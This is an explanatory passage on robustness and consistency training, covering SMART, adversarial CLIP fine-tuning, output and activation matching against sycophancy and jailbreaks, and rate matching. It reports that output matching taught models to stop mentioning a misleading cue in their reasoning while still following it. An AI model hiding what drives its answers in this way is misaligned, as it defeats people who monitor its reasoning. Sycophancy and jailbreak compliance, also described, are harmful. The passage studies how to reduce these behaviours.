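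UAT++ did worse with 500,000 images than with 200,000, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to the larger number of irrelevant images. But Carmon's team, who selected their images differently, got good results with 500,000. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 1.83 points from increasing its own selection from 200,000 to 500,000 images. Its 500,000 images also gave 0.71 points more robust accuracy than Carmon's 500,000, a further sign that selection matters.

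### Embeddings in language models and CLIP

Words can't be shifted slightly the way pixels can, so a gap penalty for language models needs another kind of perturbation. SMART, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for fine-tuning language models, perturbs the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. For classification, it penalises the KL divergence in both directions between the outputs before and after the perturbation. Like VAT and TRADES, it searches for the worst perturbation within a fixed budget. The main difference is that the perturbed vectors needn't correspond to real words, so a model whose outputs are stable under these perturbations may still change its output when someone rewrites the text.

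CLIP, a network that maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space, still takes images as input. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned its image encoder with the loss

‖φ(x') − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the one in training, and x' is the input within an L∞ budget that makes the loss as large as possible. Like ALP, this penalises a squared L2 distance, but the search maximises the penalty itself and needs no label. The fixed target φ₀(x) also prevents the encoder from removing the gap by giving every image the same vector. The new embeddings stay close to the old ones, so larger models that use CLIP to process images can adopt the encoder without retraining. Because the attack and the budget are the same as for image classifiers, the lessons about weak attacks apply directly.

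### Consistency training of language models

Language models can change their answers because of irrelevant parts of a prompt. A model may adopt a user's wrong opinion, which researchers call sycophancy, or comply with a harmful request once someone wraps it in a story, a form of jailbreak. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train models to respond to such a wrapped prompt as they would to the clean one. They compare two losses:

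output matching: −log π(y | wrapped prompt)

activation matching: ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here π is the model's probability for a whole response, and y is a response the model gave to the clean prompt before training. The activations h are the vectors inside the model, and h₀ are the activations of the model before training. The second loss averages over all layers and over the final tokens (pieces of text) that the two prompts share.

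Output matching is closely related to VAT's penalty. Averaged over many sampled responses y, its loss equals the entropy of the original model's responses to the clean prompt plus

KL(π₀(clean prompt)‖π(wrapped prompt))

where π₀ is the model before training. The entropy is constant, so training lowers a KL divergence with a fixed target, as in VAT. VAT updates its target as the network learns, whereas output matching takes it from the original model. Activation matching resembles ALP in its use of squared L2, but it compares internal vectors instead of logits and fixes the clean side.

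As with image classifiers, neither loss uses the correct answer, so if the model is wrong on the clean prompt, training teaches it to be wrong on the wrapped one too. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training strengthens existing good behaviour but doesn't create any. The L2 and KL weights aren't comparable here either. The experiments used a weight of 1 for output matching but only 0.0001 for activation matching, because even small gradients on the activations could change the model's behaviour a lot.

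The comparison with adversarial robustness is only an analogy. A wrapped prompt isn't within any small distance of the clean one, and neither loss involves a search for the worst wrapper. Training uses a set of prepared wrappers, so it is more like training on random distortions than like PGD. The TRADES bound doesn't apply, and success on familiar types of wrapper is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches for a new one.

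Before training with activation matching, Irpan and colleagues tested what a perfect match would achieve. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on wrapped prompts while replacing its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing them in only one layer gave 65%, so they matched all layers in training.

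The sycophancy experiments added a user's preference for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and tested on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The models trained were four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both losses reduced sycophancy about equally well without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Output matching raised that accuracy by about two standard errors on the two 27-billion-parameter models. Output matching also worked better against jailbreaks. Activation matching covers only the text that the clean and adversarial prompts share at the end, which limits its effect on jailbreaks that add text there.

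The responses also had to come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, they got worse results than with output matching on every model, except for a tie on sycophancy with the smallest.

### When matching outputs hides the cause

Output matching trains the whole response, including any reasoning before the answer. A clean response never mentions the user's opinion, so training also discourages the model from mentioning it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that models could learn to stop mentioning such a cue while still following it, which they call obfuscation. This is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

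Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. Let T be 1 if a response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't, p the share of responses that follow it on the wrapped prompt, and p₀ the share that give the same answer on the clean prompt. Each response to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

If the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21 and one that doesn't gets 0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can still mention the cue.

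Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B on one type of misleading cue and tested them on that type and five others. On the trained type, output matching reduced cue-following more than rate matching did. On the other five, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only rate matching lowered average cue-following for GPT OSS. Output matching made GPT OSS much more likely to follow one of the new cues, the only one that involved several turns of conversation.

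To measure obfuscation, they took the questions where adding the cue had changed the answer to the suggested one, and calculated the share of responses that mentioned the cue. Output matching substantially reduced this share for both models. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce it on any of the new cues, but did for GPT OSS on the trained cue.

This measure includes some answers that changed by chance, because Imran and colleagues sampled only one response per prompt. If training removes the real influence of a cue, chance accounts for more of the remaining changes, and the model has no reason to mention the cue when the change is due to chance. Mentions could then become rarer without any obfuscation. But for Llama, both methods reduced cue-following on new cues equally, and only output matching reduced mentions, so chance probably isn't the main explanation.

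Rate matching needs far more computation per example. It used 64 questions, with two prompts per question and 128 sampled responses per prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. Output matching used 2,048 questions with one target response each, plus 2,048 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities.
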